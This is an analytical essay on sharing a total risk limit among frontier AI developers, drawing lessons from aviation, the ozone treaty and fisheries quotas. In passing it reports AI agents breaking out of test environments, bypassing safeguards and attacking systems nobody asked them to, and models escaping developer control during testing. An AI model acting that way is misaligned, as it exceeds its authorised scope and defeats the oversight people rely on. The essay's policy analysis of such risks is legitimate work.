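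### More developers, more risk

Assurance levels do not limit the number of sources, so total risk could keep rising as more developers joined, even if every developer complied fully. The same is true of risk tolerances that each company sets for itself.

Aviation has the same gap, but it matters less there, because extra flights by other aircraft don't make a passenger's flight less safe. An AI-assisted pandemic could kill people who never used the model, so each new developer could add to everyone's risk. The biosafety levels, which deal with a danger closer to that of a pandemic, also place no limit on how many laboratories may work at level 4.

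The presence of other developers can weaken the requirements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Meta's threshold, which depends on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Taken literally, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet this threshold. With a fixed baseline, a rival's release can't lower a model's grade. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and version 3.0 of Google's framework used a baseline without generative AI.

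The objection applies to new developers, however, and not to existing ones that start to comply. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades for safety to three companies: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Suppose that three poorly protected developers each pose a risk of 1% a year, and better safeguards would cut this to 0.1%:

before: 3 × 1% = 3%

after: 3 × 0.1% = 0.3%

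Another 27 developers with the same safeguards would bring the sum back to 3%. Better safeguards could therefore offset a lot of growth in the industry, if they did cut the risk tenfold.

A regulator could also limit the number of developers or models in the top grade. This would need no estimate of risk, and it would stop the total from growing just because more companies had joined. But it would not fix the total at a known level, and it would protect established companies from competition. Someone would also have to decide who got the places. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American bills, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require advanced models to be approved before release. A regulator could use a licensing system like this to limit the number of developers or models, but licensing does not by itself set a limit.

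Alternatively, the regulator could require stronger safeguards as the number of developers grows. To keep the total risk constant, it would need to know how much risk each extra safeguard removed, and the rates needed to calculate that are missing.

### When no safeguard is good enough

The Marburg virus can have a biosafety level because suits, sealed cabinets and filtered air can contain it. A regulator might define a grade for the most dangerous AI systems and then find no adequate safeguards to require.

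Current safeguards are mostly designed for misuse. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, covers five practices: filtering training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before deployment. It focuses on attackers who don't work for a state. Only the first four practices can directly stop an attacker, since evaluations inform decisions about whether and how to release a model.

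Developers have fewer safeguards against loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls these mitigations "vastly underdeveloped" and finds that companies typically describe open research directions instead. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that AI agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

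Aviation's software levels can't solve this problem for AI models, because they depend on people having written the program to meet requirements and being able to trace each part of the code back to one. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody wrote a requirement for each of them. A developer could meet all 71 objectives for the code that runs the model and still know little about what the model will do.

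If no adequate safeguard exists for a grade, the requirement can be that nobody builds or operates a system in that grade. An aircraft that can't meet the rules does not get a certificate, and AI companies have made similar promises. Nine of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Meta says in its policy that it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't mitigate the risk.

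These promises are weaker than a refused certificate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say. A company under pressure from competitors could decide that its partly tested safeguards are adequate.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) recommends giving governments legal powers in advance. Governments would first demand information, testing and safeguards, and could then restrict access to computing power. For AI that does AI research on its own, the paper proposes limits that tighten as autonomy and capability increase. It also calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about putting the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

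A ban has to take effect before the dangerous model exists, or at least before it has finished training. Checks before release come too late for a model that could escape its developer's control, because the danger begins while the company is still testing the model or using it internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only where a model might get around oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases for training. A safety case written before training has to rely on predictions of abilities that nobody can test yet, so it needs a wide margin for error. If the predictions are wrong, the company may not discover that its model belongs in the forbidden grade until the model is already running on its computers.

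## Who could set and enforce shares for frontier AI

A ban on training the most dangerous models works only if someone can stop a company that wants to train one, and the same is true of a numerical share. The fourth condition is therefore a controlling authority, which needs four powers:

1. setting the total risk limit
2. assigning each source a share
3. checking how much of its share each source uses
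4. stopping any source that exceeds its share

Several bodies can split these powers. In civil aviation, the regulator makes the final decision on all four, but it leaves most of the second and third to the aircraft's manufacturer.

### How aviation splits the powers

The manufacturer decides how to divide the one-in-a-billion limit for a catastrophic failure condition among the possible causes. Say any of three independent faults could jam the surfaces that control an aircraft's pitch. The manufacturer allows each fault 0.3 in a billion and keeps 0.1 in reserve. If one supplier can only get its part down to 0.4, the manufacturer can give it the reserve:

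0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0 in a billion

The customer could also demand a better part or change the design. The suppliers don't have to agree among themselves, because they all work for the same customer, which writes their contracts and sees their failure data.

The manufacturer then calculates whether the design meets the limit, and the regulator reviews the calculation. The regulator can refuse a certificate, and it can also ground aircraft already in service, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019.

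The MAX also exposed a weakness in the FAA's checks. The agency lets some of a manufacturer's employees do them on its behalf, and congressional investigators found that Boeing staff in this role had not always passed safety concerns on to the agency.

Like the manufacturer, an AI developer can move part of the risk budget from one of its models to another, as Campos and colleagues proposed. But no developer can do this for its rivals' models, and moving part of one company's share to another would help a competitor.

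### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, did not sign. The accord's name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

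*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a committee of independent directors oversees all three.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on board reviews is weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have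 the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These arrangements cover part of the third power. The auditor will assess whether a company's controls work, which is different from estimating how much risk remains. The company also picks its own auditor, and the decision to halt anything stays with the company and its board, not the auditor.

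Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties. Its text does allow for turning the measures into law later. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies. It is unclear whether the commitment is a companion to the accord or another name for it. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a voluntary step towards self-regulation, so it gives the government no power to assign or enforce a share.

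The federal government's own checks are voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June set up a review of frontier models before release, but PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that developers can choose whether to take part.

### What California and the EU can enforce

California's SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk practices but makes them disclose the evidence. It also empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The report supports this approach because it produces evidence for later laws, but argues that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

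California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. If a company wrote a numerical share into its framework, the state could in principle seek a penalty for exceeding it. But no company has to include a share, and $1 million is far less than the cost of training a frontier model. The law doesn't let the state halt training or block a release.

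The European Union can do more. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer and evaluate its model. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, and can also have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026.

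A developer could escape the Commission's authority by giving up its European customers, and still train the same model in Texas. The Commission also has no total to divide, because the EU's code of practice lets each company decide how much systemic risk is acceptable. Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined in 2025, though it still has to comply with the AI Act.

### What developers have asked for

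Some developers want governments to have more power over them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory testing and for government authority to keep dangerous models off the market, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must also improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

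Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators.

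*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. It includes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which would strengthen the third power. It also includes a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a broader limit on the pace of progress. Such a law could give the government the first and fourth powers, but if every company had the same speed limit, nobody would have to divide a total.

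*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. One critic is David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts that an AI regulator would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same constraints.

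In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for common measurements, common incident-reporting procedures, and a way to fit national and international standards together. OpenAI wants the United States to lead.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) describes their aim as an agreement among AI companies with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a measure of progress, but they don't give a number for the limit or say who would enforce it.

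In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer would be judging its own proof until someone else has the power to reject it.

Developers can already stop their own training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company has paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while smaller runs continue. This is a real use of the fourth power, and OpenAI risks letting a rival get ahead during the pause. But OpenAI can also end the pause whenever it likes.

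### Why developers can't simply agree on shares

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. If five developers each promised to use no more than a fifth of a set total of computing power, they would be acting much like a cartel.

Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement that restrains competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A developer who defended an agreement by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would face the same objection.

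Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. That same month, AI chatbot subscribers sued, claiming that AI company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

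Similar public statements are weak evidence of a conspiracy, because American courts usually look for signs that companies coordinated. A signed list of shares would be much stronger evidence. The more precisely developers divided a limit among themselves, the easier it would be to sue them.

The antitrust problem mostly goes away if a government assigns the shares. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and American law generally protects competitors who lobby together for one. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In 1940, the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by arguing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The White House accord would therefore give little protection to companies that used their regular meetings to divide up computing power, though they could discuss testing methods there.

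### How much could one government control?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already make American companies slow down, and would need little time to set this up. The simplest of their four options is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

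Their ideal option is a maximum level of risk, with independent assessors judging whether each company is below it. Their example is "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Unlike a limit on computing power, this rule would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient way of building AI. But they warn that risk assessment is subjective, so the rule would be more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

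If the 1% applies to each company separately, the rule leaves the total open, just as companies' own risk tolerances do. Five companies at the limit, with independent risks, would have this chance of causing a disaster within a year:

1 − 0.99^(5 × 12) ≈ 45%

The 1% is only an illustration, and Lifland and colleagues do not recommend it.

The case for control by a single government is that frontier AI depends on a few companies. All the accord's signatories are American. One of them, Nvidia, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips with machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and the US government has used export controls and diplomacy to restrict what both can sell to China. It can therefore limit some developers that it can't regulate directly, though chips they already have will keep working.

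American shares would still not cover many developers. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, and both have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. A regulator can order a company to stop offering a model through its website, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement from November, governments declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

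Lifland and colleagues respond to Sacks's worry about China by arguing that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible, but Chinese developers also do their own research, so the American lead would probably still shrink.

China could restrain its own developers. Its internet regulator already requires many chatbots to pass a security assessment before companies offer them to the public. The difficulty is agreeing with the United States on what both countries would enforce. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The most concrete result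 so far is the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can warn one side of an accident, but it does not limit either side's risk. Some treaties divide a limit among countries with no common authority over them, but China and the United States have not started negotiating one for AI.

If the United States acted alone, it would have to start with the worldwide limit and subtract the risk created by developers it couldn't control. If the limit were 1% a year and those developers contributed 0.3%, it could divide the remaining 0.7% among American companies. If those developers caught up and their risk rose to 0.9%, the American companies would have to share 0.1%. Even closing every American company would not keep the world within the limit if the risk from the other developers rose above 1%.

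The United States could probably control most of the risk from the largest training runs, such as the risk that a model escapes while its developer is testing it, because few companies elsewhere can afford runs of that size. It has much less control over misuse. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and a foreign open-weight model may reach that level within months of an American one. American shares could therefore work while the American lead lasts, but they would not permanently limit the world's total risk.

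As of December 2026, the four powers stand as follows:

| Body | Set the total | Assign shares | Check their use | Stop whoever exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation regulator | Yes | Sets the limit for each failure condition | Reviews the manufacturer's analysis | Yes, by refusing a certificate or grounding aircraft |
| Aircraft manufacturer | No | Yes, within its own design | Yes, within its own design | Can reject parts and change the design |
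| US federal government | Not for AI | No | Only through voluntary reviews | No general power over models; can restrict chip exports |
| California | No | No | Can verify companies' claims | Can seek fines but not halt a model |
| European Commission | No | No | Can demand information and evaluate models | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Chinese government | No known total for AI | No known shares | Assesses many public chatbots before launch | Yes, within China |
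| AI developers | Each can set a limit for itself | Only among their own models | Yes, with auditors they hire | Each can stop only itself |

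## Sharing a limit without a central authority: ozone and fisheries

Sovereign states have shared out a limit on ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol since 1989, although no higher authority can force them to comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and reported production of CFCs, the main chemicals, has fallen to almost nothing. The countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic have no authority above them either. Every year since 2010, their combined quotas have exceeded the maximum that scientists recommended. Something other than a central authority must therefore explain why only the first group kept within its limit.

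### How the ozone treaty manages without an authority

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires each country to cut by a percentage from its own baseline, and states no total for the world. In the original version, industrialised countries had to hold their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then reduce it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. A country that used 100,000 ozone-weighted tonnes in 1986 could therefore use 50,000 in the last stage. Similar limits applied to production.

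With the baselines, no authority had to assign shares, the second of its four powers. Governments had to agree on only one schedule of percentages, and each country's share followed from its own records. Because the baseline year was already over when governments signed, no country could gain a larger share by making more CFCs before the treaty took effect.

The method favours countries that polluted most in the past. Developing countries had used few CFCs but wanted refrigerators, so Article 5 let them delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. For a country of a billion people, that allowed up to 300,000 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of world production in 1986. The original treaty therefore did not fully cap the world total. Later revisions completed the cap by freezing these countries' use in 1999 and ending it by 2010.

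A country may also transfer part of its production allowance to another if their combined production stays within their combined limits and both notify the treaty's secretariat. For example, if a country with an allowance of 60 tonnes transfers 10 to a country with 40, each may then produce 50 tonnes, and their combined limit is still 100.

The parties jointly hold the first power, setting the total. They can use an "adjustment" to tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the industrialised countries that vote. Under Article 2(9)(d), which *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes, the decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

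A treaty amendment, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it, which can take a parliament years. The parties still need amendments to add new chemicals. But in Copenhagen in 1992, they used an adjustment to bring forward the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* lists 22 September 1993 as the date the Copenhagen adjustments took effect for all parties. So far the parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably discourages countries from holding out.

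For the third power, checking, the treaty relies mainly on yearly reports from governments. It has no inspectors who can enter a factory without permission.

The fourth power, stopping whoever exceeds a share, has several partial replacements. Article 4 bans trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined, unless the parties find that a country is complying anyway. Outsiders lose suppliers and customers, and they lose more as more countries join. The ban gives countries a reason to join, but it does not by itself punish a member that cheats.

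Payments help persuade developing countries to join the ozone treaty and meet their targets. In 1990, the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The Fund has since approved more than $4 billion, and its agreements usually reduce the payments if a country misses its targets.

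When a member falls behind, a committee recommends help first, then warnings, and as a last resort the suspension of its treaty rights. In 1995, Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by 1996. The other parties restricted its exports and supported international funding to close its factories. Russia ended production in 2000, four years late, but a stricter penalty might have driven it out of the treaty.

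### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

The hardest test of the treaty's checks came after the phase-out was supposed to be complete. Since 2006, governments had reported close to zero production of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. The gas lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere, so its concentration was bound to fall slowly, but it began to fall even more slowly than before.

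Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used measurements of the air to estimate that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes since 2012, give or take 5,000, an increase of about 25%. Changes in the movement of air high in the atmosphere could explain part of this apparent increase, and the true increase might have been as little as half that size. The researchers thought that leaks from old foam and refrigerators did not fit the pattern of emissions and that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

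A global average can show that someone is cheating, but not who it is. To trace emissions of CFC-11, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from two stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 as polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The researchers combined the readings with weather data to simulate where the air had come from. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

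Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, about 40 to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest with the same confidence, because large parts of the world have no monitoring station close enough. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* describes the campaign group's own 2018 investigation, which supported the result for China by finding widespread illegal use among foam makers, mostly in the same region.

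Emissions then fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimates that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly less than before the rise. The Conversation (2019) reported that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories. The timing suggests that exposure and Chinese enforcement worked, though the air measurements can't show which mattered more.

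| | CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | about 7,000 |
| 2014–2017 | about 14,000 to 15,000 |
| 2019 | about 5,000 |

National reports had shown no sign of the problem. The scientists could find it because everyone's emissions accumulate in the atmosphere, including undeclared ones, and anyone with a good instrument can sample the air. But this method detects gas that has escaped, while the treaty limits production, and foam can hold CFC-11 for decades before releasing it. More than five years also passed between the start of the rise and the first paper. That delay did little harm because the extra emissions were too small to set back the ozone layer's recovery by much. Once scientists had traced the gas to China, only the Chinese government could shut the factories.

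### Mackerel quotas that add up to 130%

Mackerel are found in the coastal waters of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia catches mackerel too, mostly in international waters. Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises them on how large the total catch should be. In several recent years the coastal states accepted that figure as the total, then set themselves quotas that added up to more.

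The figures up to 2025 come from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025), in tonnes:

| Year | Scientific advice | Sum of national quotas | Quotas above advice | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 922,064 | 1,090,879 | 18% | 1,031,828 |
| 2021 | 852,284 | 1,199,103 | 41% | 1,082,656 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 49% | 1,046,702 |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 52% | 1,056,526 |
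| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 34% | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 32% | 755,143 (estimate) |
| 2026 | 174,357 | about 390,000 | about 124% | about 400,000 (expected) |

Most fleets did not cheat on a large scale, and the total catch was below the sum of the quotas in each year from 2020 to 2024. But the quotas were too high, so the stock could shrink even if every boat complied. ICES estimated that the adult stock had fallen to 2.7 million tonnes by 2025, below the 3.1 million at which scientists start to worry that too few young fish will replace the ones that die.

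The advice for 2026 fell by 70%. On 15 December 2025, Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes responded with a deal of their own, without the EU, Greenland or Russia. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets a total of 299,010 tonnes, which is 72% above the advice, and gives the four parties these shares after swaps between them:

30.55% (UK) + 26.40% (Norway) + 12.00% (Faroes) + 10.50% (Iceland) = 79.45%

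That left 20.55% for everyone else. The EU had already agreed to cut its catch by 70%, in line with the science. When talks with its neighbours failed, its ministers switched in March to a cut of 48%, which matched the four parties' total, as AFP reported in The Peninsula's *EU ups mackerel quotas to match UK despite overfishing concerns* (2026). In a letter to the fishing industry, the European Commission (2026) explained that this would avoid putting EU fishers at a disadvantage. The letter puts the coastal states' combined quotas at about 108% of the total. Russia set its own quota at 67,548 tonnes, or another 22.5%:

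108% + 22.5% ≈ 130% of a total that was itself 72% above the advice

The four parties' figure of 299,010 tonnes was among the alternatives ICES had listed. At that catch, the stock had a 57% chance of still being below the danger line in 2027, compared with 50% at the recommended catch and 39% even with a complete halt to fishing. The larger catch therefore carried a moderate extra risk for one year. Repeated overshoots are more serious, and catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010.

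This autumn, ICES estimated the adult stock at 3.2 million tonnes and advised a catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, about twice what it advised for 2026. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) quotes a representative of Scottish fishers who thinks the recovery vindicates the countries that set the 2026 total. Conservationists disagree in *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026), where one says governments came "dangerously close" to a collapse.

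Lower catches probably helped, since the fleets were expected to land little more than half as much as in 2025. But one better estimate is weak evidence that the deal worked. ICES had warned that its forecast depended heavily on assumptions about young fish, and *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), from Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, puts the stock only just above the critical limit. The newly advised catch is still 11% below the expected 2026 catch, and the countries have not yet agreed on shares.

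### Past catches, newcomers and opt-outs

Countries usually defend their claim to a share of a fish stock in one of two ways. Those with long-established fleets point to their historical catch. Others argue for zonal attachment, the principle that a country's share should reflect how much of the stock lives in its waters. When fish move, the two principles can produce very different shares.

After mackerel spread north-west into Iceland's waters, Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tonnes in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014. The Faroe Islands had fished mackerel for decades, but increased their catch from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. An agreement that set shares by catches before 2005 would have given Iceland almost nothing, so Iceland had no reason to sign one.

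When shares depend on past catches, a country that expects a deal has a reason to fish heavily before it. Norway had a 22.5% share under a 2014 agreement with the EU and the Faroes, and claimed 28.24% in the December deal, before swaps. The Commission complains that Norway and the UK raised their own shares and now want the EU to accept less than its historical share. European industry representatives said in FiskerForum that the deal rewards countries for having set "excessive and inflated quotas". They have their own interests, but the incentive they describe is real. The ozone treaty avoided this incentive by using a baseline year that had already passed.

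Many fisheries bodies also let members opt out of measures. In the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which covers international waters, a member that objects to a new measure within 50 days is not bound by it. Governments accept majority voting more readily if they can refuse a result they dislike, but the member most likely to object is the one whose fishing the measure was meant to restrict.

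That happened in 2026. In June, every NEAFC member except Russia backed a limit of 1,495 tonnes on Russian mackerel catches in international waters, only 0.5% of the four parties' total. Russia objected. The other members will no longer refuel Russian vessels that exceed the limit or take fish from them at sea, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The EU, Britain and Iceland also close their ports to vessels carrying more than the limit allows. These measures took effect on 28 August, according to Baird Maritime's *New measures in place to curb Russian mackerel fishing in North-East Atlantic* (2026).

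The measures resemble Article 4 of the ozone treaty in that they make it harder for a country to stay outside the agreement and don't need that country's consent. But they are much weaker, because Russia can refuel its own fleet, land mackerel in its own ports and eat the fish at home. Even the Commission, which proposed them, calls them insufficient.

Russia does share other fish successfully. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* that the two countries have settled their Barents Sea quotas for 2027 despite disputes over ports and fishing grounds. Since the 1970s, they have set aside some of the cod for other countries and split the rest equally. Because there are only two parties and the formula is fixed, neither can expect to gain much by reopening the division, and each knows who is responsible if the total is too high.

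### Tuna in the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean

A fisheries body can recover from this kind of failure. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets a total catch for the bluefin that spawn in the Mediterranean and divides it among its members. In 2007, it allowed 29,500 tonnes, about twice what its scientists had advised. The scientists estimated that boats caught about 61,000 tonnes.

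In 2010, Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in Atlantic bluefin under the treaty that protects endangered species. Governments voted it down, but losing the export market had become a credible threat, and ICCAT had already cut the total to 13,500 tonnes for that year. Its members shortened the fishing season, retired some boats and put observers on others. They also required documents to track the fish from boat to buyer. Japan buys much of the catch, so checks there covered many of the fleets.

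The stock grew, and by 2020 ICCAT had raised the total to 36,000 tonnes. In 2021, the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern". Several good years for young fish helped along with the rules, but the recovery would have been unlikely if boats had kept catching 61,000 tonnes.

ICCAT members can opt out as well, and Turkey has objected to its bluefin share and set a higher one. The commission has been tougher on non-members. In 1996, it told members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose vessels were undermining its limits. The stock's recovery has also allowed countries to start or resume fishing for bluefin. Norway recently won changes to the international rules that will make bluefin fishing easier for its boats, according to ABC Nyheter's *Makrellstørje-fisket blir tilpasset norske forhold* (2026).

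In the Indian Ocean, governments have struggled to agree even on how to calculate a share. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission first convened a committee on allocation criteria in 2011, but by 2025, after more than ten meetings, its members still had not agreed on a formula.

A main dispute is who owns the catch history. Suppose European boats have caught 100,000 tonnes a year, 40,000 of it in the waters of coastal states that sold them licences. If the catch history belongs to the country whose flag the boat flies, Europe can claim all 100,000 tonnes. If it belongs to the country whose waters the fish came from, Europe can claim 60,000 and the coastal states 40,000. Many coastal states are poor and want to build their own fleets. They see the first rule as making a colonial-era advantage permanent, while operators of the distant fleets see the second as confiscating their business.

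Without a formula, the commission tried basing cuts on past levels, as the ozone treaty had done. From 2017, fleets that had caught a lot of yellowfin tuna in 2014 had to reduce their catch by 5% to 15%. Smaller fleets were exempt and could keep growing, and the total catch did not fall as planned. Several members objected to a later version of the plan. Under the commission's rules, a measure stops binding all members if more than a third of them object, and in 2023 objecting members used this rule to defeat restrictions on floating devices that attract tuna.

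### Why some arrangements held

The ozone treaty covered an industry in which a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. The Barents Sea agreement has two parties. The mackerel fishery has seven, counting Russia, and each newcomer made the earlier division of the catch obsolete. But the number of parties doesn't determine the outcome on its own, since bluefin recovered even though ICCAT has more than fifty members.

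Substitutes made the ozone cuts affordable. Companies could sell refrigerators, foam and spray cans without CFCs, and DuPont expected to sell the replacements. A country that cuts its mackerel catch has no substitute for the lost fish, at least until the stock recovers, and by then a rival may have caught the fish it left. Bluefin fishers had no real substitute either, but they accepted several years of painful cuts because a trade ban might have put them out of business.

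Independent measurement worked well for CFCs but had mixed results for fish. Scientists estimate the mackerel stock from egg counts, tagged fish and trawl surveys as well as reported catches, so they can detect a decline even if governments report nothing. But a survey can't show who took the missing fish. Russia did not report how much of its 2021 and 2022 catch came from international waters, and the Commission says Russian vessels transfer fish at sea more than 100 times a year without proper monitoring. ICCAT improved its checks by tracking tuna to market.

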